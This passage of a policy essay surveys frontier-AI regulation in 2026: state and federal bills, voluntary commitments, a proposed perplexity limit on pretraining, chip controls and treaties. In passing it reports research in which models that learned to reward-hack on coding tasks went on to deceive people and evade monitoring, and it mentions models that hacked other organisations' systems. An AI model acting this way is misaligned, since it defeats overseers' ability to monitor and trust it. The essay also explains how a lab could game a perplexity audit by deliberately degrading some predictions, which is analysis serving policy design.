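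This draft does not mean that Anthropic opposes binding rules. On December 1, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again asked for federal regulation of all frontier companies, though his proposals had been poorly received. AI companies also disagree with each other. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

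### Voluntary practice as a trial

The accord's line on codification, that "over time, it may make sense", sets no date and doesn't commit Trump to act. Republican senator Thom Tillis described a similar path, telling reporters he wanted to find out which self-imposed rules the industry thought it could work within and possibly turn them into some form of certification.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* makes the general case for voluntary commitments before legislation. Good rules are hard to write for dangers that nobody has studied well, and a bad rule can block useful technology for years. If companies first try a practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it is workable. Wildeford compares this with aviation, where airlines' own standards later became the basis of federal rules. A widespread promise may also raise the standard of care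 that courts apply, as the chemical industry's code could in Canada.

Wildeford wrote this in February 2025, at the Paris summit, and acknowledged the weaknesses. Besides free riding, he pointed to companies that abandon their commitments, as Google did that month with its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. He also warned that AI may improve too quickly for rules to develop over decades, as they did in aviation, and that its disasters may be too large to learn from afterwards. He concluded that voluntary commitments should be a first step and that binding rules would probably have to follow.

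SB 53 supports part of his argument. Several companies had already published frameworks without obvious harm to their business, so opponents could hardly claim that requiring them was unworkable. But voluntary adoption shows only what companies can tolerate, not whether a framework makes a catastrophe less likely. Companies also have little reason to volunteer for the rules that would burden them most. A legislature that codifies only proven voluntary practices will tend to leave those rules out, as California and New York left out a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

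### Three federal bills

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it works |
|---|---|---|
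| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations evaluate models, and a developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet standards the government sets |

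The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond the companies' frameworks. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Maloy is the only Republican to back any of the three.

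None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a marked change within six months. In June, Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called it the best federal plan so far but thought the override made it worse than no law. The original FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced with other members in July, also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted an override, in exchange for a legal duty of care and a power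 to block models. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

Like the gene synthesis bills, these will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats will then control Congress. A month before the election, the AI industry was preparing for that change (Gold, 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*). Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

### What moved the legislators

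The state laws draw much of their content from companies' promises. The thresholds, the protection of model weights and the published framework all began as company policy, and California's legislature acknowledged this in the statute.

The companies' frameworks explain much less about why the laws exist. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul commitments, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any frontier company had a safety framework. Without frameworks to copy, California would probably still have passed some law, though perhaps later. The frameworks may also have made the law less ambitious, because a bill based on them was easier for the governor to sign than the one he had vetoed. Lobbying certainly made it less ambitious, since legislators removed the audits to meet objections, according to the Assembly's analysis.

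The incidents of 2026 cannot have caused the laws in California and New York, because both governors had approved them by the end of 2025. The incidents have mattered far more in Washington. Mythos changed the administration's position in the spring, and in September senators and advocacy groups cited models that had hacked into other organisations' systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how public alarm helped Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposite parties, press for a vote on their bill. The accord did not reduce this demand, since the December bills are stricter than the summer ones. However, a strict bill is easy to write, and no chamber has yet voted on one.

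State legislatures have influenced Congress in a more practical way. From January 2027, a company that operates nationally will have to report some incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and prepare for audits in Illinois. Differing state rules helped persuade American chemical manufacturers to accept a stronger federal law after 2009, and they give AI companies a similar reason to want one. But companies have often asked for federal law to override state laws in return for their support, and the sponsors of the December bills have so far refused.

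## Could AI companies' restraint lead to an international agreement?

American law cannot stop a developer in Beijing from building more capable models while American companies wait. A limit that slows everyone would need an international agreement.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one.

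The proposal asks companies for a voluntary commitment. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In September, however, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

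### How a limit on perplexity would work

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when predicting text it has not seen.

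To calculate perplexity, researchers record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They average the natural logarithms of these probabilities and drop the minus sign to get the loss. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses for these tokens are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options for each token. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

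OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Between those points, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This difference compounds, so over 100 tokens the better model gives the true text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

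Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68–0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor models, such as a successor to the tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

There may be little time to agree on such a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI has little held-out text and changed how it divides text into tokens. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure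 of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

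Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's internal index of what models can do. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on his post, lists these results:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The index is Anthropic's own, but there is similar evidence from outside the company. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on a different index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

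A limit on loss could also make models more dangerous by encouraging companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning. A model trained with rewards may find dishonest ways to earn them. In research Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

Perplexity is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit.

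Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler version. Suppose a model's loss must be at least 0.70 and a company's model has a loss of 0.65. The company trains the model to give one token in every hundred a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2. This raises the average loss by about 0.085, to 0.735, so the model appears to comply although it is almost as useful as before.

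Even honest scores are hard to compare, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If the first company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 170, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second seems to have gone far past a limit that the first has only just reached. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test without much trouble.

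A limit on perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is harder to fix. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn them into AI researchers better than any human. They still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party administers it, because companies could add other limits later. Pachocki acknowledged the gap and wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

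Other measures also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The public would learn more from these figures than from a loss curve, but none is as simple as the tonnes of CFCs that the Montreal Protocol limited.

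### What leading companies would gain

OpenAI has a clear reason to want binding limits on its rivals. Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing the company's most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would let a cautious company wait without falling behind.

However, a limit on the most capable models restricts the leader first. Suppose that, on a common scale where lower is better, the leading company has a loss of 0.72 and its rival 0.78, that both improve by 0.156 a year, and that they agree on a limit of 0.70. The leader reaches the limit after about seven weeks and has to stop. The rival can keep improving for about another four and a half months, until it reaches the limit too and the leader's advantage in pretraining is gone. The rival therefore has a strong reason to sign, but the leader would sign only if it cared about safety, feared a stricter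 law, or expected someone to overtake it anyway.

DuPont could expect a ban on CFCs to create a market for its more expensive substitutes. AI companies have no comparable product to sell. The skill that lets a model find and repair security flaws also lets it exploit them, so a company cannot easily remove the danger without losing the benefit.

AI companies have partial substitutes for the products a limit would restrict. A company can offer its strongest model only to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or keep making permitted models cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. A company that stopped at a limit could therefore keep competing on price and reliability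 for years. This makes a limit easier to accept, but it gives nobody a strong commercial reason to ask for one.

### Chinese developers and open models

All six companies that signed the White House accord in September are American. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. These commitments cover testing and security, but none sets a limit on capability.

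Chinese developers matter to any agreement because they are only months behind the leading developers and publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. In January 2025 DeepSeek released an open model, R1, that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Once people have copied a model, no agreement can recall it, and a limit on pretraining would not stop them from training it further. But the best open models still trail the best closed ones, so if Chinese developers joined in time, a limit on abilities that no model yet has could take effect before an open model reached them.

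More developers will also be able to reach any fixed capability limit over time because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets a company reach the same capability with less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years. An agreement that covers ten companies today might then have to cover fifty.

Companies that stop training larger models while they wait will probably keep discovering better training methods, and these unused discoveries could leak. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that if China stole them, the slowdown would probably end at once. Larsen and colleagues share the worry but reply that a delay is still useful unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would also prefer to limit research into these methods.

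### Inspections and secrets

To check a perplexity score properly, an inspector would need to see some of a company's most valuable secrets. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to review the training methods and data, and perhaps to retrain a model to bring out abilities the company has hidden. The test text would also have to stay secret, because a company that had seen it could train its model to do badly on it.

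Companies are already uneasy about sharing much less than an international agreement would require. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores took some thought because they show competitors where the company stands. Anthropic, which redacted parts of METR's public assessment, now plans to have evaluators from several organisations verify its figures and report incidents. An American company might accept such evaluators from a nonprofit in California, but the US government seems much less likely to let inspectors approved by China do the same work.

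A sealed test could protect some secrets by running on the company's own computers and releasing only the score. But the score would not show whether the company had a more capable model in another building.

Limiting computing power may be easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. They would still need to know what companies were using the chips for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work improves a model's abilities, so that an agreement could restrict that work and leave companies free to do safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than leave a loophole. The simplest rule would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would be easy to check but would also limit safety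 research. Chemical inspectors had an easier job, since they could test for a banned substance without learning how a factory made its other products.

### What rivals may agree

Competition law is another obstacle, because a promise among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' motives.

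Competition law does not automatically excuse an agreement between competitors because it is meant to improve safety. A society of American engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had held back a safer technology, not a dangerous one, but the case shows that an agreement to slow technical progress can be illegal even if it does not fix prices.

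AI companies have several lawful options. Each could adopt the same published limit by itself, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something companies could do individually, but any company could later drop its limit. They could also write technical safety standards through an open body. Courts treat such standards more leniently than a deal to restrict output, but a standard that slowed the whole industry would attract closer scrutiny.

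Governments can remove the antitrust risk. Congress could pass an exemption, or an agency could impose the limit itself. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The more an agreement restrains its members, the more they may need a law to make it legal. Companies that really want to slow down therefore have a reason to ask for binding rules, though companies that don't can also use the legal risk as a respectable excuse for not acting.

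### Chips as a penalty

The Montreal Protocol pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those outside it. An AI agreement could do the same by restricting access to AI chips, because very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

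The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls slow Chinese developers but do not reward restraint, because a Chinese company that accepted a limit on its models would face the same controls as one that refused. The rules could exempt developers that kept to an agreed limit, as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-member countries that met its limits from its trade restrictions, but so far the US government has used the rules for other purposes. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

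Chip restrictions will also become less useful as China develops its own chips. And they could not be used against the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers. If the United States left an agreement, other countries would need another way to put pressure on it. China could use its control of rare earth metals, whose export it restricted in 2025, but this would harm many industries unrelated to AI.

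### What governments have agreed so far

| Step | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from 2023 | None | Declarations by governments and promises by companies |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binds countries that ratify it, once in force | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | None | Reports on evidence and provides a forum |
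| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No treaty | Lets the two governments exchange views and report incidents |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It gives each country considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it would do little to stop a company from training a more capable model. China did not take part in drafting it.

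Companies' self-restraint contributed little to this treaty. Governments wrote it to protect rights, and they began their discussions years before the leading AI companies made their promises at the White House.

The summits became less ambitious over time. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. That August, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue, but the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. In September, American officials said they rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

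The United States and China then took a modest joint step during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for handling incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis.

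An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into the other's computers, but it does not limit what either country builds. The two leaders also disagreed in public about the danger. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Within a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

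Governments can act on a danger before scientists fully agree about it, as they did when they negotiated the Vienna Convention on ozone. But by 1986 the United States was pressing other countries to control CFCs, whereas it is now resisting international rules on AI, a field in which it has the most capable developers.

### Industry bodies with a regulator behind them

Some researchers think companies can achieve a lot without a treaty. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies have been key to improving safety. They address their recommendations to national regulators and to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

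The history of American nuclear power shows why regulators matter. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the industry's own inspectors gained real influence only after the government had closed the plant. The inspectors worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the companies that ran nuclear plants founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute inspects and grades its members' plants. It repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom in the 1980s, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

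Nuclear companies also had less reason to race. Most sold electricity in their own regions, so they did not compete with each other. An accident at one plant could also turn the public against all of them. An accident at one AI company could likewise hurt the reputation of the others, but each company can win customers from the others by releasing a better model first.

In nuclear power, too, an international industry body came before a treaty, but the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 prompted both. Operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Governments had acted before the companies on one point, adopting a treaty on the early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the disaster. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 has a similar purpose,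 but no comparable treaty supports it.

### Promises with penalties

Mathematical models of technology races suggest that promises can work if breaking them carries a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models developers racing for a prize, each of whom can move faster by taking risks.

In a simplified example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only one is careless, it always wins, but there is a 30% chance of an accident that destroys the prize, so carelessness is worth 70 to it and its careful rival gets nothing. If both are careless, each can expect 35. Each company does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up expecting 35 when they could have had 50.

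A promise alone doesn't change the companies' incentives, since a company that breaks it still gets 70. An agreement that binds the two companies only if both join, and fines any careless signatory 25, would change them. Breaking the promise would then be worth 45, less than the 50 from keeping it. Both companies would also prefer signing to refusing, which would leave each with 35. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, however, the fine must exceed 40 to deter carelessness.

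Han and colleagues found that commitments of this kind led to good outcomes across the short races they studied, whether the penalty came from other developers or from an institution. Punishing every developer that took risks, including those that had promised nothing, could do harm when the risk was small and faster progress was valuable. The result supports voluntary agreements only if they include a penalty and a reliable way to detect cheating. Neither the White House accord nor OpenAI's proposal includes a fine, and no institution can currently fine both an American and a Chinese developer for breaking a shared limit.

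### A national accord or a treaty

Supporters of the White House accord can argue that a national agreement is better than waiting for a treaty. The six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months, while a treaty might take years. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its recent rate, it would drop by about 0.47 during three years of negotiation. That is far more than it fell between GPT-3.5 and the first models to solve open mathematical problems. Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" and said that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

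Critics reply that the accord may not be much of a start. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would partly answer Wheeler's objection, but the accord would still not cover any Chinese developer.

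The two approaches are compatible if the national one creates something that other countries can use. Auditors who learn to test American models could later help design international inspections, as chemical companies did by trying out draft rules at their own plants. A national accord could also hinder an international one if officials treated it as proof that no further agreement was necessary, or if its secrecy rules prevented them from sharing methods with other countries.

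History is only a limited guide to whether AI companies' restraint could lead to an international agreement. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and draws different lessons from each. Which lesson applies depends on facts about AI that are still in dispute. If dangerous models will always need enormous data centres, governments can monitor equipment, much as they monitor nuclear material. If a small company can soon train one on ordinary hardware, AI will be more like encryption, which spread as software despite American export controls.
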